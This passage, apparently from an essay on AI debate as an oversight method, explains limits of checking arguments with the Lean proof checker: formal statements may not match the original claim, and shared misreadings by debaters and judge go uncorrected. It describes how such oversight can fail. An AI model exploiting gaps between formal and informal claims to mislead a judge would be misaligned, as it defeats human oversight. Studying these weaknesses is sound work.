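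But Lean checks only formal statements, so someone has to translate the original claim into one. Lean will accept a proof that 0.999… equals 1 if the user defines 0.999… as a real number, the limit of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but it can't check whether a student who doubts the claim means the same thing. A less obvious problem is that Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula containing division may not mean quite what a mathematician would expect. If the debaters and the judge all misread a formal statement in the same way, a valid proof of it won't correct their mistake.

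Many of the claims that developers most want to check, such as that a study used sound methods or that a new AI system is safe, have no complete formal version. Debaters could still send the mathematical parts of an argument to a proof checker, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest. The judge would then only have to decide whether the formal translation matches the original argument and whether the premises about the world are true.
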